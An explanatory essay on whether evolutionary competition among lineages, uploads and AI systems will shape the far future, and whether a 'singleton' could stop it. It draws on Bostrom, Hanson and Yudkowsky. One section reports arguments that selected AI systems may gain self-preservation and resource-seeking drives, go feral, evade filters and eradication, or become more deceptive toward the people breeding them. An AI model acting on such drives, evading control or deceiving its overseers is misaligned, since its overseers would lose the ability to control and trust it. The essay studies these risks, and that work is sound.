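# Will competition between lineages shape the far future, and could a singleton prevent it?

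## The question and Bostrom's argument

Writers on the long-run future sometimes ask whether anyone will choose what it looks like. Suppose that many groups with different goals last for thousands or millions of years, and that no authority governs them all. The groups that spread fastest will end up with most of the land, energy and matter. The future will then resemble those groups, even if their founders wanted something else and nobody likes the result. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that if this process leads somewhere terrible, the only way to redirect it is to form a "singleton", a world order with one highest decision-maker.

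### Terms

A lineage is a chain of ancestors and descendants that passes on traits. Its members may be people, firms, states, civilisations or minds that run on computers. A religious community whose children mostly stay in it is a lineage, and so is a string of companies that each began as an offshoot of the one before.

The fitness of a type is its expected rate of increase, in numbers or resources, in a given environment. Bostrom's examples include the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women bear nine children on average by the figures he cites, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members have sworn off children and so have a fitness of zero. A fitter type is not necessarily a better one. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but their success would not be a good thing.

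Selection is the change in a population's make-up that follows when some heritable types increase faster than others. Nobody has to intend it. A sect that started as one person in ten thousand, had nine children per woman while its neighbours had two, and kept all its children in the faith would outnumber everyone else by the seventh generation. Selection can also work through imitation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how, when one group has an advantage, the others either adopt its practice or lose their resources to it.

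The fitness function is the rule that determines how fast each type increases. It depends partly on nature and partly on institutions. A tax on large families, for example, would slow the imaginary sect's growth without changing its members. Being able to change the fitness function without changing the types themselves is important to Bostrom's remedy.

An upload is a mind run on a computer as a detailed emulation of a particular brain. In the procedure Bostrom sketches, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, reconstruct a map of the neurons and their connections, and then run a model of that network on a powerful enough computer. Nobody can do this with a human brain today. Uploads come up often in this debate because their owners could copy them like software, so one skilled worker might become a thousand within a day.

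Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agent" for any being that remains conscious and pursues some activities for their own sake, such as friendship, jokes, music, philosophy, or sport. He compares uploads of this sort to people who enjoy growing their own vegetables or knitting their own cardigans but are less efficient than those who buy from specialists.

### The argument in four steps

Bostrom does not number his steps, but the reasoning runs like this.

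1. Fitness and value can come apart. They already do so in a small way: a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would give all he could to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human tastes for play and company helped our ancestors to reproduce, and they may not help our successors. Bostrom imagines one future in which minds outsource so many of their functions that no conscious being remains, and another in which conscious workers do nothing but work.
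2. Unregulated competition favours fitness. If some agents give up leisure, or even consciousness, and grow faster for it, their share of the population rises, even if they began as a small minority.
3. Local restraint fails. A state that protected eudaemonic life inside its own borders would lose ground to rivals that put everything into growth.
4. So, if the default course of evolution is bad, only a singleton can change it. A singleton has no outside competitors, and can therefore afford a fitness function under which eudaemonic agents thrive.

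The second step is close to true by definition, at least where traits are heritable and there is enough time. The first and third steps contain most of the substantive claims: that the fittest way of living will be much fitter than the ways worth living, and that nobody can keep living in a worthwhile but less fit way if others do not.

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional. He says that we have no strong reason either to accept or to reject the view that evolution will go badly by default, and he recommends agnosticism. Someone could accept all four steps of his argument and still expect a pleasant future, because the fittest beings might turn out to be conscious and fond of music. Even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcomes, he writes, what to promote now is a separate question, because a singleton might raise other risks, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

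Bostrom also describes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, as a species usually does when a better competitor moves into its niche. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would be using up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgement depends on a view about value as well as one about evolution. Someone who wants a good civilisation to exist, but does not much mind how much of the universe it fills, could find the second outcome tolerable.

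### The Panglossian view

Bostrom argues against an attitude he calls the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. People who hold this view see a history of progress from simple replicators to animals with minds, then to language and reason, and recently to longer lives and greater wealth. They infer that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will continue to lead to good outcomes.

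The first of Bostrom's two replies is that the past success may have been luck. We would have trouble noticing if it was, because of what he calls an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is filtered because only certain histories produce observers. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before any creature could wonder about its origins. Every creature that did wonder would live on one of the remaining 0.1% and look back on an unbroken run of success.

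Let H be the hypothesis that life nearly always rises to intelligence and L the hypothesis that it does so on one planet in a thousand. Let E be the observation that our own planet's history led to observers. Given that there is someone to make the observation, E is certain under both hypotheses, so P(E | H) / P(E | L) = 1 and E does not change the odds between H and L. Some philosophers would reject this ratio because they hold that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.

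The filter also applies only to the history that had to happen for observers to exist. Observers would have existed with or without the industrial revolution, so the filter gives no reason to discount the gains of the last few centuries, which are probably what most optimists have in mind.

Bostrom relies mainly on the other reply, which does cover recent gains. Even if past progress was reliable, it may have depended on conditions that will not last. He attributes the rise in average income to the economy growing faster than the population. This was possible because people reproduce slowly and want fewer children than they could support. Without those two limits on population growth, incomes could fall back towards subsistence.

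In a handbook chapter on the governance of artificial intelligence, Dafoe (2022) considers the same optimistic objection, that the long-term trends of history have favoured humanity. He answers that life did not obviously improve after people took up farming. He suggests that the gains since industrialisation may have come because machines made human labour more productive and because strong states needed educated, free and supportive citizens. Artificial intelligence could end these conditions if it replaced human labour and reduced the authorities' need for popular support. An optimist can reply that a trend should continue for as long as its causes do. That seems right, but it concedes the main point, that the argument should be about the trend's causes rather than its length.

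### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Many arrangements would qualify as a singleton. Bostrom's two papers mention a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a stable alliance of leading powers. The strangest example is a self-enforcing moral code, which might require its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. If the code's demands were enough to coordinate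 action across the whole of society, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, even if it had no capital, parliament or ruler.

A singleton could also contain many different agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background rules that its inhabitants hardly noticed. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from joint restraint but each has a reason to defect.

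A world government is a narrower concept than a singleton. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* adapts Max Weber's definition of the state to define a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over all of human civilisation, including any part of it in space. Such a government would be one form of singleton if it were secure, but a moral code could also be a singleton without having a monopoly on force. A government that ruled only the Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. Bostrom's broad definition makes his thesis easier to defend, perhaps too easy.

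### Evolutionary futures and value erosion

Two later terms help separate the prediction from the verdict. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His test compares what actually happens with what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, had they been able to choose deliberately. A compromise that leaves everybody a little unhappy does not count as evolutionary if it is a bargain those actors might have struck. Competition that someone set up on purpose, as when a society lets firms compete for customers, does not count either.

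An evolutionary future is neither good nor bad by definition. It might be very good, and Assadi leaves open how good or bad it would be. He describes two ways it could come about. Competition might settle into a stable state that lasts indefinitely, or it might change what the actors value. In the second case, a later generation could stop the competition and choose freely, but its choice would still be shaped by the competition that came before.

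Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, introduced the phrase "value erosion" for the bad case, generalising from safety. Developers in a race may cut corners on safety because it reduces performance. They have the same incentive to sacrifice anything else people care about that reduces performance, and Dafoe offers privacy and relative equality as possible present-day examples. In the long run, he wrote, such competition could spread forms of life, whether countries, companies or autonomous machines, that lock in bad values. He cites Bostrom's 2004 chapter as an earlier discussion of this. Assadi reserves the term for an outcome grave enough to count as an existential risk, a drastic and permanent loss of what the future could have been worth. On that definition, one can be confident of an evolutionary future while being quite unsure whether it will bring value erosion.

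### How the debate developed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked what advanced civilisations would do with the galaxy and why we see no sign of them. He assumed that colonists differ in their values, that colonies are free to act on those differences, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems, so the first to arrive keeps them. Under these assumptions, the leading edge of settlement eventually consists of those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted. Hanson thus worked out the second step of Bostrom's argument for one kind of competition, the race to settle new star systems.

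The two men read each other's work. Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments, and Bostrom thanked Hanson. Bostrom circulated a draft of his paper in May 2001 and published it as a book chapter in 2004. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the personalities that prevail among our descendants depend on how strongly those descendants coordinate during a crucial era. To that extent, he and Bostrom agree about the structure of the problem.

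In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation that wants happy lives could compete almost exactly as well as one that wants only to expand. It would expand at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn its resources to welfare. Shulman grants that fitness and value differ as goals, but he denies that a lineage must give up much fitness to keep its values. If he is right, the third step is no longer convincing. Hanson replied in the comments that the plan could work for competitors who were patient enough, but that it needed a lot of foresight and self-control.

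Assadi disputes the word "only" in the fourth step. He names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage, which would let local authorities ignore their rivals without losing control of their own future. Some forms of the second are compatible with Bostrom's argument, since he already counts a stable alliance as a singleton. The third is harder to reconcile with it, because a world of secure, separate authorities has no highest decision-maker.

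Hanson later objected to the remedy. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably prevent interstellar colonisation, since distant colonies would threaten its control, and that it would slowly rot and drag civilisation down with it. This objection is compatible with every step of Bostrom's argument.

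## What selection needs in order to change values and institutions

Bostrom's second step, that unregulated competition favours fitness, holds only where selection can operate. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for selection in 1970, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) restates them as variation, heredity and differential propagation. Members of a population must differ in some trait, descendants must tend to resemble their ancestors in it, and types with different versions of the trait must grow at different rates. These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to companies. If some trading companies reinvest their profits while others pay them out, offshoots keep the parent's policy, and the reinvestors grow faster, reinvestment will become more common.

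If these conditions are met, there will be some selection, but not necessarily enough to matter. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether there will be enough.

### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on the mathematics of evolution, found an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Let z be a lineage's value for the trait, and let w be its fitness, here the factor by which its numbers or resources multiply over one period. Then

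change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where w̄ is mean fitness, E is an average over the present population, and Δz is the difference between a lineage's descendants and the lineage as it is now.

The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive when lineages with more of the trait grow faster. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, covers every way that descendants differ from their ancestors, whether through copying errors, learning, or deliberate redesign. Fast-growing lineages count for more in the transmission term because they have more descendants.

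Suppose half of a civilisation's communities spend 10% of their income on music and the other half spend 30%, so the average is 20%. Over a century, the communities that spend less grow by a factor of 1.2 and the others stay the same size. Mean fitness is 1.1, the covariance between fitness and spending is −1 percentage point, and selection lowers the average by about 0.9 points. If every community also grows a little fonder of music during that century and raises its spending by one point, the average ends slightly higher than it began, because this small change in taste more than offsets the effect of the 20% difference in growth.

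The selection term depends only on relative fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives the example of a gene whose bearer saves the whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because its rivals benefit just as much. Likewise, a civilisation that averted a disaster for everyone would not increase its share by doing so, and its share would shrink a little if it alone supplied the resources.

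Kenneth Harris of University College London derives an equivalent form of the equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). If the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect, the transmission term is zero, and mean fitness rises each period by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. This result is a version of Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Variance is never negative, so mean fitness keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain. If copying is imperfect, mean fitness is not guaranteed to rise.

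The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues illustrates this. Each run began with twenty agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. For 25 rounds they did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. Another imposed no fine but charged one unit per token (a short piece of text). The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rules and got no feedback.

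Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, output fell by about half and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though nothing there penalised accuracy. Agents that wrote less got more sums wrong, and across all agents the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. The selection term depends only on covariance, so a trait can disappear because it accompanies something that is penalised, even if the trait itself is not. Curiosity or kindness could disappear for the same reason if it accompanied slow work.

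In a third, neutral set of runs, the experimenters removed agents at random and copied random survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that change could be chance, but the model doing the rewording may have tended to add advice about working carefully. That would be a transmission effect, and it could account for up to half of the improvement in the market with fines.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

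If two types grow at constant annual rates r₁ and r₂ and always breed true, the ratio of their shares after t years is the starting ratio multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)t). A type that starts with one-millionth of the total and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster reaches half the total after ln(1,000,000)/0.001, or about 13,800 years. With a one-percentage-point advantage, it takes about 1,400 years.

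Nobody would notice for most of that time. After 6,900 years, the type with the smaller advantage would still hold only a tenth of one per cent. The starting share matters little, because a type that began at one in a billion would need only another 6,900 years. This is why people who think in millions of years take tiny advantages seriously.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the difference in growth stays constant for 13,800 years, more than twice the length of recorded history. How large and steady such differences were among past human societies is an empirical question. The total population also can't grow exponentially for long. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that every entity takes up room, so a population spreading over a surface can grow no faster than the square of time.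 The formula for shares can still hold in a full world, but only if resources pass from one lineage to another.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

A lineage's share of the total can shrink even if the lineage keeps everything it has. Suppose the faster type grows at 2% a year and the slower at 1%. By the time the faster type has risen from one-millionth of the total to half, the slower one has also grown a million-fold. If the slower type's growth rate were negative, it would be dying out. Bostrom uses "outcompeted" for both cases, and he regrets even a loss of share because it would leave eudaemonic agents with fewer resources than they could have had.

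Bostrom adds that strict property rights might confine the damage to resources that the eudaemonic agents never owned. These agents might also settle some new territory before their more efficient rivals took the rest. But he doubts that they could protect their property forever.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, Bostrom allows that agents without worthwhile lives could do good on balance if they enlarged the total, and he gives the example of non-sentient robots that own property. A falling share is therefore harmful only if it leaves the eudaemonic agents with less than they would have had without the competition. One per cent of a vast economy may be worth more than the whole of a small one. Bostrom's verdict looks strongest for things in fixed supply, such as stars, and weakest where the competitors create wealth that would not otherwise exist.

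### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought that limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics were enough to create selection pressure. Yudkowsky asks how much selection pressure these conditions create.

Selection can build up changes only if traits are copied accurately over many generations. Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, and a spin-off does not get copies of them. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection more than four generations back has no effect on the companies that exist now. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage has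 time to spread, which takes 768 generations by Yudkowsky's figures, and another gene can then build on it. He compares bankruptcy to the early death of certain stars, which leaves us seeing fewer short-lived stars but does not make new stars inherit the longevity of the survivors.

His other example is self-replicating nanodevices, machines built atom by atom that could copy themselves with digital precision. They would have excellent inheritance but too little variation. Designers could encrypt the building instructions so that one altered bit would scramble them all. Some assembly faults might still pass from parent to offspring, but Yudkowsky expects their effects to be minute, such as a device copying itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The devices would also run out of material. One that weighed a trillionth of a gram would need only about 130 doublings to use up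 the mass of the Earth. After that, hardly any new copies would be made, so there would be hardly any further selection.

Yudkowsky's full list of requirements is much longer than Lewontin's. It includes substantial variation in both the trait and reproduction, a lasting correlation between them, accurate inheritance over long periods and frequent births, all continuing through many rounds of selection. But these are requirements for producing complex adaptations, such as an eye. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he describes how slowly such adaptations evolve, with one part taking a thousand generations and the part that depends on it then taking another thousand.

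A commenter on the essay about corporations replied that selection may have important results without producing new complexity. If a mutation disabled the off-switch in a single nanodevice, its descendants could multiply without limit. An initially very rare kind of space coloniser could come to dominate the frontier without becoming more sophisticated.

That reply seems right, and it preserves most of Bostrom's second step. Selection only has to determine which inventions spread, because people and machines can do the inventing. Yudkowsky says that human designers contribute thousands of bits of information to a company's structure, while bankruptcy contributes a handful. Twenty bits, or twenty doublings of the odds, would take a type from one in a million to about half of the population.

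Accurate inheritance still matters for this kind of sorting. Let s be the faster type's advantage, r₁ − r₂, and suppose that each year a fraction u of its members, or of their wealth, moves to the slower type and none moves back. The faster type's share settles at 1 − u/s if u is smaller than s, but cannot grow if u is larger. With an advantage of 0.1 points a year, a lineage that lost more than about 3% of its members in each thirty-year generation could not increase its share. With a one-point advantage, the limit would be about a quarter. The imaginary sect described earlier, with nine children per woman, would still gain on its neighbours if it kept more than two of every nine children.

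So Yudkowsky's objection applies well to weak selection among things that copy badly, which probably include most companies and many human traditions. It has little force when advantages are large or when minds can copy themselves exactly.

A second commenter observed that a successful idea can also pass from one company to another without anything like reproduction. In that case, the business practice spreads rather than the company. Another participant doubted even that, writing that manufacturers had been hearing about statistical quality control since the 1930s and few had adopted it.

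### Error correction and new variants

Eudaemonic agents might hope to avoid the problem by never producing a fitness-maximiser. They can reasonably hope to avoid producing one through random copying errors. The simplest way to correct such errors is to keep three copies of a message and use the majority value at each position. If each copy independently has an error in one binary digit in a hundred million, the majority will be wrong for about three digits in ten quadrillion. Bostrom accepts that advanced societies could make copying errors negligible. Uploads could check a copy against the original several times before running it. Biological parents could scan embryos for mutations, or avoid the reshuffling of genes by cloning.

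Bostrom replies that random error is only one source of new types. Uploads that share mental modules might combine them in ways that produce unexpected behaviour, and improving a faculty or adding a new one might do the same. People also change as they grow up and meet new ideas, and someone may become a single-minded maximiser after showing no sign of it at birth. Preventing all of this might require a completely static society without experiments, enhancement or social reform, which he thinks undesirable in itself.

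The appendix to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit learned improvements, and agent-directed evolution, in which the agents themselves control where to search for improvements. Error-correcting codes do not prevent the last two, because a learned or chosen change is not an error.

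In a footnote, Bostrom suggests handling those with what he calls a safety pact. You would give some trusted agents the power to undo your self-modifications if they judged that your earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself. This might catch a sudden corruption of values, but it is less clear that it would catch a slow one, because the agents could approve each small change even if the original self would have rejected the total. Guarding against that would require keeping a very old overseer in charge.

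He also points out that some fitness-seekers already exist. He writes that surely some living people would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. Removing them from the population by any ethical and practical method seems hopeless. Bostrom concludes that preventing dangerous types from arising can at most supplement other measures, such as a law against building powerful machines with goals hostile to human values.

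Accurate copying makes fitness-seekers a bigger problem, because it preserves their values as faithfully as anyone else's. In the calculation above, reducing u gives the faster type a larger final share, and with perfect copying it takes over completely. Defections from the faster type would slow its growth, but error correction would prevent them.

Harris reaches a related result for artificial intelligences that design their own successors. He models their history as a branching tree on which no program ever recurs. Fitness need not rise on such a tree. In the simplest case, each program designs exactly one successor, each worse than the last, and selection has no alternatives to act on. Selection becomes effective when programs can copy themselves faithfully. If fitness has an upper bound, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself,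 then fitness converges on the highest value the programs can reach.

Imperfect copying can also change which type wins. Harris describes a biological effect known as "survival of the flattest", in which a fast-growing type loses to a slower one because so many of its offspring mutate into something useless. In his model with two inherited traits, a population on a fitness peak as narrow as the typical mutation grows at only 38% of the rate at the top of the peak. On a peak ten times as wide, the figure is about 90%, so the wider peak could be half as high and still win. By analogy, a way of life that survives careless imitation might outlast a more productive one that works only when people follow it exactly. This would help eudaemonic agents slightly if their way of life tolerates imperfect copying better than its rivals do, but nobody has shown that it does.

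### Few lineages and long lives

The discussion so far assumes that growth follows the average, but in a small population it often doesn't. Yudkowsky cites the standard result that a single new variant's chance of taking over a large population is roughly twice its advantage, so a variant with a 3% advantage succeeds about 6% of the time. Otherwise it dies out by chance while it is still rare.

In a population of fixed size N, the chance that a single copy of a variant with advantage s per generation eventually replaces all others is usually approximated as (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)). In a world of twenty great powers, one with a 3% advantage would have about an 8% chance of becoming the ancestor of all later powers, compared with 5% if it had no advantage. With a 0.1% advantage, its chance would be 5.1%, so the outcome would be practically random.

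The neutral runs by Pilgrim and colleagues had populations of this size. Although agents lived or died at random, an average of only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages survived the 25 rounds, and the largest made up about a third of the final population. An observer who saw only the end of such a run might easily have credited the leading lineage with some special merit. By contrast, selection was strong in the market that charged for tokens, where eight out of ten runs ended with every agent descended from one founder.

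Luck can outweigh a small growth advantage for a long time, even among immortal civilisations. Suppose two of them differ in average growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, but luck moves the difference up or down by about 10 points in a typical year. The advantage adds up in proportion to time and the luck in proportion to its square root, so the advantage matches the typical effect of luck only after 10,000 years. A civilisation may well suffer some irreversible disaster before then. With a one-point advantage, it would take a century.

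If the far future contains only a few enormous lineages, chance may determine which of them prevails. That would still trouble anyone who wants the future to be chosen, but it weakens the case for Bostrom's particular dystopias, because luck doesn't favour beings that work without pause or have lost consciousness. However, one civilisation might contain billions of uploads competing with each other, and selection among them could be intense even if selection between civilisations was negligible.

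### Do artificial intelligences meet the conditions?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), he expects this to give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. AI systems vary, developers copy and modify the ones that work, and products that fail lose their users.

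The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They deny that this necessarily makes AI systems selfish, because the outcome depends largely on who controls reproduction. Humans breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and they mostly want obedient and helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich distinguish this domestication from blind selection, in which systems would copy themselves without supervision, and they agree that blind selection would be dangerous.

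Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026), between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but are much more worried about moving from the first to the second. Boudry quotes their main objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). People breed farm animals for traits like milk yield that have no bearing on who is in charge, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that lets humans stay in control. Copying is also easy and widely available, so a system that its maker bred to be docile may go on to users who select for virality or for skill at evading filters. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend absolute, centralised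 human control over AI reproduction.

Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require a single breeder. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without a central plan, and their differing tastes made one uniform result less likely. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and are no harder to switch off, but this example is weak because a chess program deals only with chess. He is more persuasive about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents that his critics present as a step towards an ecosystem. He points out that its designers chose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. He concedes that some AI systems will plausibly go feral one day, and that attempts to eradicate them would favour those best at escaping. He expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, in which neither side is finally defeated. Boudry's *What Does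 AI Want?* reports that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published a shorter version of his case with a brief reply from his three critics.

The experiment with arithmetic agents partly supports each side. It shows that language-model agents can meet Lewontin's conditions and that their behaviour then changes in a direction nobody rewarded. But the experimenters did all the copying and wrote all the rules, so it was a case of breeding, and their rules gave credit for wrong answers. Harris adds that if breeders rely on their own judgement, and a system gains resources both by being capable and by deceiving them, selection will increase both capability and deception. He suggests that objective tests would reduce the risk.

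None of the parties disputes that someone currently sets the fitness function for AI, but for Bostrom's argument it matters at least as much whether they are free to set it differently. Boudry says that when a company breeds a system for addictiveness, the harm comes from human intentions such as profit-making, not from blind evolution. That is true of the system, but if companies that refuse to breed such systems lose customers to companies that do, then the companies are themselves under selection that no one directs.

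## How cheap copying and scarce resources would sharpen competition

Bostrom argues that average income has risen because people reproduce slowly and want few children. These limits also slow selection among human families. If both limits disappeared, small differences in efficiency could decide who survives.

### The evolutionary disequilibrium

In 1798 the English political economist Thomas Malthus argued that the poor could never permanently escape poverty. If their condition improved, more of their children would survive, and the larger population would push incomes back down. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom explains that this didn't happen over the next two centuries because output grew faster than population. World output had been growing by about 3% a year for three decades, while population was growing by just over 1%. At those rates, average income doubles about every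 35 years.

Bostrom thinks this gap exists because humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Our ancestors didn't need to want descendants directly, because wanting sex and caring for the resulting children was enough. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra children alive. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct desire for big families, an aversion to contraceptives, and perhaps a dislike of long education. Culture might produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, for instance, have kept growing even though many members leave.

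He also cites a 2001 twin study of Western women, in which Roman Catholics had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. He takes this study and a 2003 review as evidence that genes influence how many children people have.

The speed of the change depends on heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The version of Fisher's theorem described earlier implies that average family size should rise each generation by roughly the heritability times the variance in family size, divided by the mean. Suppose the mean is two children, the variance is also two, and the heritability is 0.2. Average family size then rises by 0.2 children per generation, or one child in about 150 years. With a heritability of 0.05, the same change takes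 about 600 years.

Any such projection is fragile, because a heritability estimate describes one population in one set of circumstances. A new contraceptive or a rise in housing costs could change which genes affect family size, and cultural traits can change even faster. Bostrom's figure of nine children per Hutterite woman goes back to a 1953 study, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since then. His argument doesn't depend on which group has large families, as long as some group does, but it does require the pressure toward large families to last longer than the circumstances that produce it.

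Assadi suggests that technology now changes so quickly that an advantageous practice rarely has time to spread through selection before something else becomes advantageous. If technological progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to spread such practices.

### Hanson's "dream time"

Economic growth can't outpace population growth forever. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Economic growth must therefore nearly stop at some point, and any subgroup that keeps multiplying afterwards will push average income down towards subsistence. Hanson names the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as groups that already grow much faster than their neighbours.

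He calls our own period a dream time because wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that don't help them reproduce. He expects our distant descendants, like our foraging ancestors, to be too poor to make such mistakes often, but still "basically happy". He allows one exception, strong central control of fertility. The introduction to *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about uploads, describes it as strong regulation by a government that spans the universe. Such a government would be close to Bostrom's singleton.

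A reader of the post objected that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes trouble, so some regions might be crowded and poor while populations stay small in others. That's possible, but most people would then live in the crowded regions, and the other regions would have to keep them out. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years after the post, Hanson admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be.

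Average income can also fall without anyone becoming poorer. If 99 million newcomers with incomes of $1,000 join a million people with incomes of $50,000, the average falls to $1,490, but the original million lose nothing, provided their property is secure. The Malthusian argument predicts that a typical member of the population will be poor, but a minority that has few children could still be rich.

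### What copying changes

A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs around fifteen years to mature. An upload's copies would be adults from the start, with all of the original's skills, and could make copies of their own. Bostrom suggests that an upload population might double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single upload would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days. One upload that already wanted descendants would be enough to start this growth, so the desire would not have to evolve first.

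Each copy needs a computer to run on, so the supply of hardware would soon limit the population. That supply depends on matter and energy, which can't grow exponentially for long. Suppose a civilisation expands at the speed of light in all directions through evenly spread matter. The volume within its reach grows with the cube of time, and the volume it adds each year grows with the square. If its resources are R = kt³, where k is a constant, their proportional growth rate is

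(dR/dt)/R = 3/t

After 300 years of expansion, resources grow by 1% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003%. From year 300 onwards, a population that grows by a steady 1% a year has fewer resources per member each year. Better technology could get more out of each atom, but Hanson's calculation shows that it couldn't do this forever.

Bostrom argues that if copying remained unlimited, a government could not solve the problem by promising every upload enough to live on, because the programme would soon go bankrupt however fast the economy grew. Suppose the programme initially costs one-millionth of total output, the economy doubles every four weeks, and the number of claimants doubles every week. In four weeks the cost grows sixteenfold and the economy twofold, so the cost as a share of output grows eightfold. After about 27 weeks the programme would cost more than the economy's total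 output. A shortage of hardware would stop the copying before then, but the government still couldn't keep its promise to everyone who wanted another copy.

The government could instead make a fixed payment to each original person and let that person's copies share it. This would be affordable, but it wouldn't guarantee anyone a minimum income, because each new copy would reduce the others' shares. To guarantee every individual a decent income, someone has to limit the number of individuals.

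### Subsistence wages in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book describes an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the effect on wages with a company that needs a thousand programmers. The company can find one outstanding programmer and copy her a thousand times. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. The extra copies push wages down until each copy earns barely enough to rent its hardware.

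Hanson assumed ems would arrive well before artificial intelligence could match people, which looks less likely now than it did in 2016. But the argument about wages applies to any worker that is cheap to copy.

Copying would also change how ems rest. Alexander, drawing on the book, imagines a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital saves a copy of her in that rested state, runs it until it tires, deletes it, and starts again from the saved copy. Another em might spend every day on holiday while a thousand fresh copies of it each work for 24 hours and then disappear. Every worker would remember a life of leisure, but at any moment 99.9% of the company's ems would be at work. An em with $10 in savings could retire by running slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, and a 1% return on the savings would cover it.

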